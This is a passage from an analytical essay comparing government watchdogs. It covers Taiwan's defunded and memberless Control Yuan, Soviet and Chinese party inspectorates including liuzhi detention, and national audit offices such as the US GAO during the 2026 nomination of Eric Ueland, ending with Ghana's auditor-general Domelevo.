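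Members of the Control Yuan can investigate complaints, demand that government bodies correct their conduct, and impeach officials. Two members must propose an impeachment and at least nine others must review it before a disciplinary court decides on the punishment. The Control Yuan also includes the national auditor and has a smaller set of duties covering politicians' asset declarations and political donations.

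The modern Control Yuan has no real equivalent of remonstrance. Since 1997 only the legislature has been able to start an impeachment of the president. Control Yuan members are much safer than Ming censors, but they depend on the president, who nominates them, and on the legislature, which approves them and votes on their budget.

### The empty years, 2005 to 2008

The third group of members finished its term on 31 January 2005. President Chen Shui-bian, of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), had sent the legislature 29 nominees six weeks earlier. The KMT and its allies, who held the majority, kept the nominations off the agenda.

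Taiwan's constitutional court held in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 632* (2007) that the legislature could not constitutionally refuse to deal with the nominations, because the constitution required the work of its institutions "not to be interrupted for even a day". By then the interruption had lasted two and a half years. Members took office again only in August 2008, after the KMT had won the presidency as well.

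The gap fell during the case of Chiang Kuo-ching, an airman whom the military executed in 1997 after a military court convicted him on a confession obtained by torture. Members from three successive terms handled the case, according to an official cited by Lo, Fang and colleagues in *TPP vows to abolish the Control Yuan*. A Control Yuan investigation helped to reopen the case, and a military court cleared him in 2011.

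The Control Yuan also had vacancies when one party held both the presidency and the legislature. In 2014 legislators rejected eleven of President Ma Ying-jeou's nominees by secret ballot, although his own party held the majority. The Control Yuan (2018) recorded that only 18 members served until January 2018, when a new DPP majority approved eleven more. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that the vote followed party lines.

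### What happened in 2026

The sixth term began in 2020 under Chen Chu, a former secretary-general to a DPP president. The DPP-majority legislature approved her by 65 votes to 3, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The opposition took this as proof that the ruling party had appointed its own inspector. The 2024 elections gave the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) joint control of the legislature, and with it the means to act on that view.

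The legislature first cut the Control Yuan's operating funds in the 2025 budget from 240 million Taiwan dollars to 10 million, or by 96 per cent. The Control Yuan could still pay its staff, who account for most of its spending, but it had little left to fund their work. It halted many investigations and warned that it might not be able to pay its utility bills, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court agreed to hear the Control Yuan's challenge. The legislature had recently rejected all seven nominees for vacant seats on that court.

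In the summer of 2026 the KMT proposed cutting roughly another 300 million, including members' pay. It argued that the posts were sinecures (Hioe 2026). The budget passed on 14 August removed the special allowances of the Control Yuan and nineteen other bodies, according to 大纪元's *台湾立法院总预算案三读 删减数达480亿* (2026).

By then the Control Yuan had no members. President Lai Ching-te's government had named 29 candidates in June, with Chen Yung-hsing, a former head of the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, as its choice for Control Yuan president. The legislature had not voted on them when the old members' term expired on 31 July, and it scheduled an open ballot for 29 September. On that day the KMT and TPP rejected all 27 candidates put to the vote (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees*, 2026).

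The 2007 ruling is little help against this, because it requires the legislature to vote on candidates but not to approve them. In 2005 the legislature had refused to consider the candidates, whereas in 2026 it held hearings, voted and rejected them all. The DPP can argue with some force that a blanket rejection intended to close the institution abuses the power of approval, but a court would have trouble telling such a rejection from 27 separate decisions that a candidate was unsuitable.

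Without members, the remaining staff can receive and analyse complaints but cannot open investigations, impeach anyone or demand corrections. They can still police political donations and declarations of assets. *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan* (Lin, Chen and Chin, 2026) describes a dispute this caused in September. The two opposition parties accused the Control Yuan of protecting a DPP minister by no longer publishing certain disclosures about officials, even though it had frozen the assets of Ko Wen-je, a former TPP chairman. The Control Yuan replied that publication in such a case required a formal censure by members, of whom it had none, while the law on donations required no censure.

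If that reading of the law is right, the opposition disabled the Control Yuan's main powers over the government but left in place the powers that had been used against one of the opposition's own leaders. That would be strange for parties that complain about a lack of scrutiny of the DPP. They answer that the Control Yuan never scrutinised the DPP seriously, so they had little to lose.

### Whether to keep it

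Parties on all sides support abolishing the Control Yuan. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that the DPP's caucus leader called abolition a long-held party position. The parties disagree about whether to write a replacement into the constitution first or to withhold resources from the institution until it can be abolished.

The opposition's best argument is that a president who chooses all the members can fill the institution with political friends whenever the president's party also controls the legislature, as happened in 2020. The requirement to stay above party politics can do little to prevent this. The TPP also cites the low output of the last term, in which members investigated 1,300 of 82,000 complaints, or fewer than 2 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any complaints office receives many letters that are trivial, repetitive or outside its powers, and the percentage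 doesn't show how many of the other 80,700 deserved an investigation.

Supporters of keeping the Control Yuan for now argue that some people have nowhere else to take their complaints. In a statement carried by 張 (2026), in *國民黨、民眾黨全面封殺監察院人事案！司改會：誰來回應人民冤屈*, the Judicial Reform Foundation, a legal campaign group, listed several death penalty cases in which investigations had exposed official failings. The foundation has often criticised the Control Yuan, and it had asked legislators to judge the candidates one by one, not to approve them all. It objected that complainants would now wait indefinitely with no substitute in place.

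That seems right, at least about the timing. The arguments for replacing the Control Yuan are respectable, but they don't justify leaving complaints uninvestigated in the meantime.

Choosing a replacement is harder. Some scholars and the TPP would give the control power to the legislature. This would end the need for two overseers to agree, but it would revive Sun's worry about a parliament that uses investigations to bully the executive, and a legislature controlled by the president's party might not investigate at all. The legislature's legal bureau has pointed to Sweden, which has a parliamentary ombudsman and a separate audit office, according to 吳 (2026), in *立院明表決監察委員人事案 陳永興籲勿讓憲政機關空轉*. Splitting the work would at least stop a fight over one set of appointments from halting all of it, though Taiwan's parties would still have to agree on an ombudsman.

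Each of these plans needs a constitutional amendment, which requires a three-quarters vote in the legislature and then the support of more than half of all eligible voters. Chen Yung-hsing, the rejected candidate for president of the Control Yuan, argued that parties serious about abolition should first lower these thresholds (林, 2026, *陳永興：國人不樂見監察院空轉、籲立院理性行使同意權*). The only amendment to reach the voters under the current rules, a 2022 proposal to lower the voting age to 18, won more votes for than against but fell millions of votes short of the threshold.

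## Watchdogs that answer to a ruling party: from Rabkrin to China's National Supervisory Commission

After seizing power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks had few trained administrators, so they kept many of the tsar's officials, whom they distrusted. They wanted an office to watch the whole state administration for the party. The Chinese Communist Party later built a much larger one. Both offices served a party leadership, as the imperial censors had served an emperor.

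### Workers as inspectors

In February 1920 the Soviet government reorganised its state control department as the People's Commissariat of Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, or Rabkrin. A people's commissariat was a ministry, and this one had to check that the others ran efficiently and carried out decrees. According to Baron's *Rabkrin*, Joseph Stalin, who had headed the old department, stayed in charge until the spring of 1922. He held several other posts, and historians think his deputy did most of the work.

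In notes to Stalin in January 1920, published as *Remarks on and Addenda to Drafts for Rules* (1928), Vladimir Lenin proposed that all working people, and especially women, take turns as inspectors. People who could not read would start as listeners or witnesses, and those who had proved themselves would get almost full rights. Inspectors would usually visit an office two or three at a time, so as not to waste the clerks' working hours, and would pay special attention to stores of food, fuel and tools.

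A worker on a short visit had no career in the ministry to protect, and so was harder to influence in the ways Tirole described. But such a worker could count sacks of flour more easily than check accounts. Permanent staff did much of the work. They numbered about 12,000 by 1922, four times as many as the tsar's state control office had employed. Many had come from that office, and they were poorly paid.

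### Lenin's redesign

Lenin fell seriously ill in 1922 and spent part of his last working months writing about Rabkrin's failure. In *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923) he wrote that it did not "enjoy the slightest authority" and that no institution was worse organised. He wanted new staff to be recommended by several Communists and to pass tests on management and how the state worked.

He had published the main plan a few weeks earlier, in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection* (1923). Rabkrin would shrink to three or four hundred well-paid specialists and merge with the Central Control Commission, the body that disciplined party members. The party congress would add 75 to 100 workers and peasants to the commission, who would have the same rights as members of the Central Committee, which governed the party between congresses.

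A fixed number of these new members would attend every meeting of the Politburo, the small group of leaders who took the main decisions. They would receive the papers at least a day in advance, except in emergencies. Lenin wanted them to form a "compact group" that would let nobody's authority, including the General Secretary's, stop them from asking questions and checking documents. Stalin was General Secretary, and earlier that month Lenin had dictated a note recommending his removal from the post.

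Some officials objected to merging a party body with a state body. Lenin answered that the foreign ministry already worked this way, and that the merger was the only guarantee of success. His argument had merit, because an inspector who spoke for the party could stand up to any minister. But the plan depended on who chose the new members. As General Secretary, Stalin already had great influence over the appointment of provincial party secretaries, who in turn influenced the choice of congress delegates. He might well have ended up picking the people who were supposed to question him.

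### The merged inspectorate as a weapon

Leon Trotsky, who was not a neutral witness, later wrote that most of the Politburo opposed the plan and did not want to print Lenin's article. The April 1923 congress approved the merger but greatly weakened the check on the leaders. Only the control commission's inner board could attend Central Committee meetings, where it had no vote, and three of its members could sit in on the Politburo. E. A. Rees argued in *State Control in Soviet Russia* (1987) that this removed the radical core of Lenin's scheme.

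The inspectorate kept strong powers over lower-ranking officials. Its statute, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Rabkrin Established* (1923), allowed it to demand documents from any state body, summon officials and propose their dismissal. Under a 1924 amendment, a manager who disagreed with a proposal had to object immediately, and if Rabkrin rejected the objection, the dispute went to a higher authority.

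The party leaders soon used the joint meetings of the Central Committee and the control commission against Trotsky. In October 1923 he criticized the leadership in a letter to both bodies (republished by the World Socialist Web Site, 2023). The letter drew heavily on Lenin's last writings. A joint meeting condemned him by 102 votes to 2. In 1927 the two bodies expelled him from the Central Committee and then from the party. Lenin had hoped that a larger commission would reduce the danger of a split, but it mainly gave Stalin's side a bigger majority.

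Sergo Ordzhonikidze, a close ally of Stalin, ran the joint agency from 1926 to 1930. Baron calls it a powerful political weapon under him and notes that it pushed for unrealistic industrial targets in the first five-year plan. The agency was now promoting policies whose results it was supposed to inspect, a combination that American law forbids for inspectors general. Complaints to its central complaints bureau rose from 4,000 in 1927 to 43,000 in 1929, as peasants protested against the forced creation of collective farms, a policy the agency had helped prepare.

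The original idea of worker inspectors partly survived. *Formation of Soviet control bodies (1926–1934)* (Mitrokhin 2024) uses archives to study how the authorities drew workers into inspection while they looked for an acceptable model of control. But the leaders no longer wanted general inspection. Stalin told the 1934 party congress that it was now necessary to check whether people were carrying out the centre's decisions.

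The congress dissolved Rabkrin and divided its work between a weak state commission under the government and a party commission under the Central Committee. Jan Rudzutak, the last head of the joint agency, died in Stalin's purges four years later.

### Two masters in every Chinese city

The Chinese Communist Party set up a discipline commission in 1949, abolished its successor during the Cultural Revolution and restored the system in 1978 under the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI). Every province, city and county has a commission below the CCDI. The party constitution of 1982 put each local commission under both the party committee at its own level and the commission one level up.

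The local committee had more control over the inspectors. Its secretary, the most powerful official in the area, could influence their budget and careers, and inspectors usually sought the committee's consent before opening an important case. The secretary also had some of the best opportunities to take bribes.

In November 2013, a year after Xi Jinping became party leader, the Central Committee gave higher discipline commissions more control over lower ones. Local commissions now had to report leads and cases to the commission above them as well as to the local party committee, which made it harder for a local party secretary to suppress them. The higher commission, working with the party's personnel department, also took the lead in nominating the heads and deputy heads of the commission below. The CCDI placed its own teams in central ministries and party offices, and sent more temporary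 inspection groups to the provinces.

Like the Italian lottery for municipal auditors, the reform reduced local leaders' power to choose who inspected them. It is still under way. In his January 2026 work report, Li Xi, the head of the CCDI, announced that discipline teams were now stationed in all centrally run companies. He also described moving deputy heads of city and county commissions to other areas, because inspectors in a small place know the people they inspect. The Ming scholar Gu Yanwu had defended short tours of duty for much the same reason.

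Party discipline applied only to party members. In March 2018 China's legislature created the National Supervisory Commission (NSC), whose authority covers everyone who exercises public power, including judges, managers of public hospitals and village heads. It absorbed the government's supervision ministry and the prosecutors' anti-corruption departments. It also shares offices and staff with the CCDI, an arrangement that combines party and state control as Lenin proposed, but on a far larger scale.

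### Detention without a lawyer

Before 2018 the CCDI relied on *shuanggui*, an order to appear at an appointed time and place. According to Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, the official then disappeared, with no access to colleagues, family or a lawyer, and prosecutors began to collect criminal evidence only after the party had reached its own verdict.

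The Supervision Law of 2018 replaced this practice with *liuzhi*, usually translated as "retention in custody". *Liuzhi* has a basis in statute and a three-month limit, which investigators can extend once by another three months. City and county commissions need approval from the commission above them to use it. But detainees still have no right to see a lawyer, and no court reviews the detention.

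Supporters argue that bribery leaves few traces and that a powerful suspect could warn accomplices or pressure witnesses. That is a fair argument for holding a suspect briefly, but a weak one for holding them for six months without legal advice. Courts need to test any confession obtained in those conditions carefully. Lorentzen and Lu found no announced investigation from the campaign's first three years that had ended in dropped charges or exoneration. It is much more likely that prosecutors and judges deferred to the commission than that it chose its cases with extraordinary care.

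The legislature amended the law in December 2024, with effect from June 2025. If a suspect could face ten years or more in prison, the NSC can now approve two more months of detention, for a total of eight. Provincial and national investigators can also restart the detention period once, with the NSC's approval, if they discover another serious offence. The amendment also added milder measures, including custody for about a week and an order to remain available while living at home. Use of *liuzhi* has not yet fallen. Commissions detained 38,000 people under it in 2024 and, as Li Xi reported, 47,000 in 2025.

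Inspectors with this much power are obvious targets for bribery. Since 2014, the CCDI has had an office that investigates its own staff. Li Xi reported that in 2025 the commissions opened cases against 4,119 of their own people and detained 313. He also promised a report by the NSC to the legislature's standing committee and a procedure for complaints about unlawful investigations.

The internal cases show that the commissions act against some of their own staff, but those cases give little indication of how much misconduct goes undetected. The internal office answers to the leaders of the organisation it checks, and the party directs the legislature that hears the NSC's report.

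### Nearly a million punishments a year

The commissions punished 983,000 people in 2025, up from 889,000 in 2024, according to Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. They included 69 senior officials, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *China punishes 69 senior officials in 2025 graft crackdown* (2026). Official totals for the first nine months of 2025 show 3.144 million petitions and complaints received (宋, 2025, *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次*). The official total for the first three quarters in 董 and 孙 (2026), *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部*, is 680,000 people punished, including 105 officials at or above the provincial or ministerial level.

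| | All of 2025 | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 1,012,000 | 789,000 | 800,000 |
| People punished | 983,000 | 677,000 | 680,000 |
| Officials of provincial or ministerial rank and above: new investigations | 115 | 90 | 73 |
| Officials of provincial or ministerial rank and above: punished | 69 | 41 | 105 |

The total number of punishments has hardly grown, although a commentator in Radio Free Asia's *中共前三季处分105名省部级及以上官员* (2026) called the latest ones a large-scale movement inside the party. Punishments of top officials, however, more than doubled while new investigations of them fell, so many of those punished in 2026 were probably already under investigation in 2025.

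Most of the people punished are far from the top. In the 2026 figures, about 467,000 of the 680,000 held no official rank and worked in places such as villages and companies. Few go to prison. Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged 29,000 people with duty-related crimes in 2025, or about 3 for every 100 people the commissions punished that year. The rest mostly received penalties such as warnings, demotions and expulsion from the party.

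None of these totals can show whether corruption is falling. A rise in cases may mean more bribery or more energetic inspectors.

### Corruption, rivals or both

Land prices are better evidence because they do not come from the commissions. In *Busting the "Princelings"* (2019), Ting Chen and James Kai-sing Kung examined more than a million land sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016. Companies with ties to Politburo members paid less than half what other companies did. Provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were also more likely to be promoted to the national leadership.

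Chen and Kung then compared nearby plots, often within 500 metres of each other, to separate favouritism from differences in location. The discounts shrank by about 43 per cent in provinces that central inspection teams had targeted, and by about 32 per cent where Xi had appointed a new party secretary. This is good evidence that the campaign reduced one expensive kind of corruption, though officials may have moved some of the favours into forms that don't show up in land prices.

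Lorentzen and Lu studied who was investigated in the campaign. They collected the names of more than 1,000 people whose investigations the CCDI announced between November 2012 and September 2015, and searched official documents and the Chinese press for reports of patron-client ties. They ranked each person by the number and importance of his followers in the resulting network.

The three most important civilians in the network were Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body; Ling Jihua, a former close aide to the previous leader; and Su Rong, a provincial party secretary. Bo Xilai, widely seen as Xi's most serious rival, ranked only 49th. If Xi had mainly wanted to destroy Bo's following, more of Bo's associates would probably have fallen.

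Lorentzen and Lu also found more investigations in cities where companies had complained of corruption and bad courts in a 2012 survey, although the survey covered only 23 cities. They found that before the campaign, faster economic growth improved a city leader's chance of promotion in most of China, but not in the three provinces where Zhou, Ling and Su were strongest. In those provinces, leaders of more corrupt cities were more likely to be promoted. This gave the party a plausible reason to break up these networks, whatever Xi's personal motives were.

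But among 322 top provincial leaders, the campaign caught nobody with a potential personal tie to Xi. Ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee gave no such protection. Lorentzen and Lu concluded that the campaign both attacked corruption and consolidated Xi's power.

That seems the best reading, with some reservations. A shared home town, university or workplace usually counted as a tie, but it need not mean friendship. The map of patrons also depends on what the party allowed journalists to print after an arrest. And Xi's associates might have been unusually honest, though it is very unlikely that all of them were.

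The exemption for Xi's associates seems to have depended on his wishes, and it has not lasted. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a general who had risen to the Politburo under Xi. Semafor's *China's record corruption crackdown* (2025) noted that by the end of that year the campaign had caught several Politburo members and dozens of other senior figures.

*Decline of Factions* makes the related point that officials below the top can't reliably tell whether the campaign is aimed at rivals, public opinion or corruption. This gives them reason to avoid both taking bribes and displeasing Xi, so the aims of curbing corruption and securing loyalty may support each other. However, Wang and Dickson (2021), who compared surveys from before and during the campaign, argued that exposing corrupt officials can make citizens think worse of the whole system.

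### Nobody above the leader

China's constitution protects the supervisory commissions from interference by administrative bodies, social organisations and individuals, but doesn't mention interference by the Communist Party. The party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection works under the Central Committee, its head sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, and investigations of the most senior officials need the leaders' approval. Zhou Yongkang was investigated only after he had retired from the Standing Committee.

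Li Xi told the CCDI in January 2026 that the most fundamental rule of political discipline was to uphold the authority of the Central Committee "with Xi Jinping at its core". An inspector who investigated Xi would therefore break the most fundamental rule that inspectors enforce. Lenin's plan gave the control commission a right to question the General Secretary, but the Chinese system has no equivalent right.

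In the same report, Li Xi admitted that the heads of party and state organisations are hard to supervise because their superiors are too far away, their colleagues are too soft on them, and their subordinates find it difficult. The reforms since 2013 have tried to strengthen supervision from above, which can work for a mayor or a provincial secretary. Xi Jinping has no superior, so only his colleagues and subordinates are left to supervise him.

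## National auditors who report to parliament

Imperial censors and party inspectors had nobody to turn to when the ruler was the problem, but a supreme audit institution, or national auditor, can usually turn to parliament if parliament is willing to listen.

National auditors' oldest task is to check that the accounts are right and the spending was legal. Most now also carry out performance audits, in which they judge whether a programme was worth the money. Bracken (2026), in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, mentions a recent example from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the American national auditor. The GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit. The building then proved unsuitable for the detention centre the department wanted.

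### One auditor, a court or a board

Britain and many of its former colonies each have one auditor general, who runs the audit office and takes personal responsibility for its reports. Britain's auditor general serves a single ten-year term. A House of Commons committee, chaired by an opposition member, questions officials about the findings.

France, Italy and Portugal have courts of accounts. Their senior members are judges with judicial tenure, and the courts can penalise officials who mishandle money as well as report on them. The French court, which Napoleon founded in 1807, assists both parliament and the government, so its ties to parliament are looser than those of a British auditor.

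In other countries a board takes the decisions together. Japan's has three commissioners. Indonesia's has nine members, whom the lower house of parliament elects.

A single auditor can act quickly, but a government that wants to silence the office has only one person to get rid of. A board is harder to silence that way, though its members may soften a report to agree on it. Judges have the safest jobs, but court procedure is slow and suits questions of legality better than value for money.

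### The Lima and Mexico declarations

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the auditors' professional body, adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration, Mexico Declaration* contains both that declaration and its 2007 successor.

Under the Lima Declaration, a country's constitution should establish the audit institution and set the degree of independence it needs, and a supreme court should protect it from interference. The constitution should also guarantee the independence of the people who make the institution's decisions and specify how they can lose their posts. The careers of audit staff must not depend on the bodies they audit.

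National auditors should be able to apply for funds directly to whoever decides the national budget, and to spend what they receive as they see fit. They should have access to all records of financial management. Every year, they should make a public report to parliament or another responsible public body.

The Lima Declaration acknowledged that state institutions "cannot be absolutely independent", since they are part of the state, and asked only for the independence that auditors need to do their work. This was realistic, because someone has to choose the auditor, write the audit law and approve the budget. The declaration left the rules for appointing and removing auditors to each country's constitution, and most of the trouble has come from those rules.

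The drafters also distinguished external auditors from audit units inside a department, which are "necessarily" subordinate to its head. An American inspector general is closer to an internal auditor, but has far more legal protection than most.

Thirty years later INTOSAI tried to be more specific. The Mexico Declaration has eight principles:

1. A legal framework that sets out the institution's independence in detail and works in practice.
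2. Heads with long, fixed terms and legal immunity for their official acts, and a process of appointment and removal that keeps them independent of the executive.
3. A broad mandate, and freedom to choose what to audit and how.
4. Unrestricted access to information.
5. The right and the duty to report on their work.
6. Freedom to decide what reports contain and when they appear, and to publish them.
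7. Effective ways to follow up recommendations.
8. Enough money and staff, which the auditors manage themselves and the executive does not control.

INTOSAI called the detailed provisions under these headings an ideal and admitted that no institution met all of them. The subcommittee that prepared the text included the auditors of Austria and Sweden but also those of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. A country's agreement to the principles is therefore weak evidence that its government follows them.

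The United Nations General Assembly backed the principles in two resolutions. In resolution 66/209, of December 2011, it recognised that auditors can work objectively only if they are independent of the bodies they audit, and encouraged governments to apply both declarations in a way consistent with their national institutions. In resolution 69/228, of December 2014, it asked governments to consider auditors' independence, their capacity and better public accounting when setting the development goals for the years after 2015. Neither resolution is legally binding, but an auditor under attack can point to a standard that the government's own diplomats accepted.

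### A comptroller general who is very hard to remove

The GAO has about 3,000 employees and belongs to the legislative branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves for fifteen years and cannot be reappointed, under the statute published on govinfo. The comptroller general therefore does not need to please anyone to win a second term.

The president nominates the comptroller general and the Senate confirms the choice. Before the nomination, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties is supposed to recommend at least three people.

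According to FindLaw's *31 U.S.C. § 703*, Congress can remove a comptroller general by impeachment, or by joint resolution after a hearing. The resolution must be based on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or morally disgraceful conduct. It also needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never removed a comptroller general. Michael Atkinson, by comparison, was entitled to thirty days' notice.

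The drawback of this protection became clear in 1986. Congress had passed a law the year before to force down the budget deficit. Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* explains that the comptroller general would determine the necessary spending cuts and the president would then order them. The US Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* because deciding on the cuts was executive work, which Congress could not give to an official it had the power to remove.

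Seven justices voted for this result, though two of them had separate reasons, according to FindLaw's record of the case. Justice Byron White dissented. He thought removal was so difficult, and so dependent on the president's agreement, that Congress did not really control the comptroller general. White was probably right about how the office worked in practice, but the majority based its decision on the formal power to remove, even though nobody had ever used it.

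The comptroller general can audit the executive and report on it but cannot run any part of it. The Trump administration goes further and concludes that the GAO has no authority over the executive branch at all. Agencies need not obey a GAO opinion, but that doesn't affect whether the opinion is correct.

### The vacancy since December 2025

Gene Dodaro's fifteen-year term as comptroller general ended on 29 December 2025, during what Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at the GAO for more than thirty years, became acting head.

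Trump had no say in who became acting comptroller general. The law requires the comptroller general to designate an acting successor, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the Washington ethics group CREW, notes that the statute on temporarily filling vacant executive posts does not apply to the GAO. The GAO carried on much as before, whereas Taiwan's Control Yuan lost most of its powers when its members' terms ran out.

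The GAO also continued to find against the administration. In September 2026 it concluded that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million of spending through a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel funds made so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress has to act. Russell Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replied that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal views depended on which party held the presidency. The quarrel goes back to Trump's first term, when the GAO found in January 2020 that the OMB had broken the law by withholding military aid from Ukraine, aid that also featured in Trump's first impeachment.

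On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, to lead the GAO. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) called the choice of a top OMB official unprecedented. The commission of congressional leaders had not met.

Krawzak's *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026) recounts past searches for a GAO chief. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and President Ronald Reagan chose one of them. In the 1990s its members interviewed candidates for months but could not agree, so each party sent President Bill Clinton a list. Clinton had his own list and nominated the only man on all three. The search that led to Dodaro's appointment in 2010 took about two years and some twenty interviews, and again ended in separate lists.

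In the search for the next leader of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Republican staff of the Senate committee that handles the nomination asked Democratic offices on a Wednesday afternoon for names by eight the next morning. Heckman (2026), in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, reported that leading Democrats called the process a sham. Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, answered that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had also sent separate lists the last time. They had, but those lists followed a real search that led to candidates both parties could accept.

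The statute calls for recommendations, which every earlier president followed, but it gives nobody an obvious way to force the commission to meet.

Ueland knows the legislature that the GAO works for, because he was staff director of the Senate Budget Committee and chief of staff to a Senate majority leader. Former politicians have run audit institutions elsewhere. Pierre Moscovici had been France's finance minister, but he left that post six years before he took over the country's court of accounts in 2020. Ueland would come straight from the OMB and could be auditing decisions he helped make.

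At his hearing on 19 November, Ueland promised not to be "a stooge" or "a lackey". Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *'I'm not here as a plant'* that he also said he had barely discussed the job with Vought. The promises persuaded at least one doubter, the Republican senator John Curtis, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, was not convinced, and said Ueland had merely repeated the president's objections to the 1974 law against withholding funds, which the GAO helps to enforce.

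In a letter, 540 former GAO employees wrote that the career staff might go on producing good work under Ueland, but that if one party regarded the leadership as partisan, its members could easily dismiss the evidence. This could happen even if Ueland kept every promise, and it is the best reason to insist on a nominee whom both parties accept.

The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, and the full Senate had not voted as of 5 December. Republicans wanted to finish before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept Ueland out of a planned group vote on nominees, so the Senate would have to consider Ueland individually (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*).

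This single vote matters far more because the auditor is so hard to remove. If the Senate confirms Ueland by the end of the year, his term will run until late 2041. The removal rule was meant to protect the auditor from the president, but it could end up protecting an ally of Trump's from the new Congress. To remove Ueland, Congress would need one of the listed causes and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

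*Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in September a coalition of groups from across the political spectrum had proposed that Congress appoint the comptroller general itself. This would fit the Mexico Declaration better than presidential nomination does. But it would help little when the president's party controls Congress, unless the rules also required support from the minority.

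The GAO's budget depends on Congress too. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) compared two plans for the 2027 financial year. A House committee wanted to cut the GAO's money by 25 per cent and stop the comptroller general from suing over withheld funds without specific permission from Congress. A draft from the Senate's Republican appropriators would instead raise the budget by nearly 6 per cent, to 860 million dollars, and leave the power to sue unchanged. The two chambers had until 11 December to agree or pass another temporary measure. The House plan shows that a legislature can also threaten its own auditor, especially when the majority belongs to the president's party.

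### What auditors report about their own independence

The INTOSAI Development Initiative surveys national auditors every three years. Its *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* covered 166 institutions and found a decline in independence for the third time running. The average score was 73 out of 100, one point lower than in 2020 among institutions that took part both times.

The average fell by only one point, but the details are more worrying. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions*, a May 2026 study by the OECD and IDI, reports that the score for financial and administrative autonomy fell by four points. Some 44 per cent of institutions reported interference in their budget process, such as cuts or late payments, and 74 per cent had to submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which is one of the bodies they audit. Only 20 per cent sent their budgets straight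 to the legislature, as the Lima Declaration allows. Fewer than half had full access to information.

The average share of audit reports that institutions published also fell, from 77 to 69 per cent, and 14 per cent of institutions had no freedom to publish. But the share of institutions that could appeal to a supreme court or its equivalent against interference rose from 39 to 43 per cent.

These answers come from the auditors themselves and could mislead in either direction. Auditors who want a bigger budget have a reason to complain about the finance ministry, while auditors controlled by the government have a reason to report that all is well. If a country's answers suddenly improve, it may have solved the problem, or it may have replaced its auditor with a more compliant one.

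For the 2026 study, researchers looked for explanations outside the law. They visited Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Liberia, Morocco and Paraguay, interviewed officials and others, and received questionnaire replies from 50 audit institutions. When the auditors named things that weakened their independence, 57 per cent of the answers concerned the law and 43 per cent informal factors such as political habits and relationships. Informal factors made up 58 per cent of the answers about what strengthened it.

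The percentages measure how common each answer was, not how much each factor matters, so they don't show that habits protect auditors better than statutes do. The general point is still convincing. According to the OECD study, governments can ignore or bypass a rule that conflicts with their interests if nobody enforces it, which fairly describes what happened to the American commission in November 2026. Informal habits, good or bad, can also become law over time.

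The study also found a less dramatic threat. Where ministries keep poor accounts and have weak internal controls, the national auditor may get drawn into doing their accounting and control work, and then has to audit systems that the audit office helped to run. This can damage the auditor's independence even if no minister intends it.

### Ghana: leave, then retirement

President John Mahama appointed Daniel Domelevo as Ghana's auditor-general at the end of 2016, days before leaving office. Besides reporting, Ghana's auditor-general can disallow unlawful spending and order the people responsible to repay it. Domelevo used this power against a senior minister, Yaw Osafo-Maafo, and others over about a million dollars paid to the investigations firm Kroll. He said he had seen no proof that the firm had done the work. Osafo-Maafo denied wrongdoing, and the High Court later ruled in his favour.

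In mid-2020 President Nana Akufo-Addo told Domelevo to take 123 days of accumulated leave. The presidency said labour law entitled workers to annual leave and did not let them give it up. Domelevo objected that the order threatened his constitutional independence. The presidency then added his untaken leave from 2017, bringing the total to 167 days.

Domelevo came back in March 2021 to a dispute about his age. Some records gave his year of birth as 1960, which would have put him past the retirement age of sixty. He said he was born in 1961 and that the earlier date was a mistake. The presidency treated him as already retired, and his deputy, who had been acting in his place, later got the job.

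In May 2023 Ghana's Supreme Court held that the order to take leave had been unconstitutional, but Domelevo did not return. The records did conflict, and a government could reasonably have asked an independent body to settle the matter. The leave order is much harder to defend, since it kept him out of office for months without any of the steps the constitution required for removing him. When Mahama won back the presidency in 2024, he put Domelevo on a committee to gather evidence of corruption under the previous government. The appointment gave Domelevo's critics a new argument that he had been partisan in 2020, though it doesn't prove that he was.

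### Sierra Leone: three years of suspension

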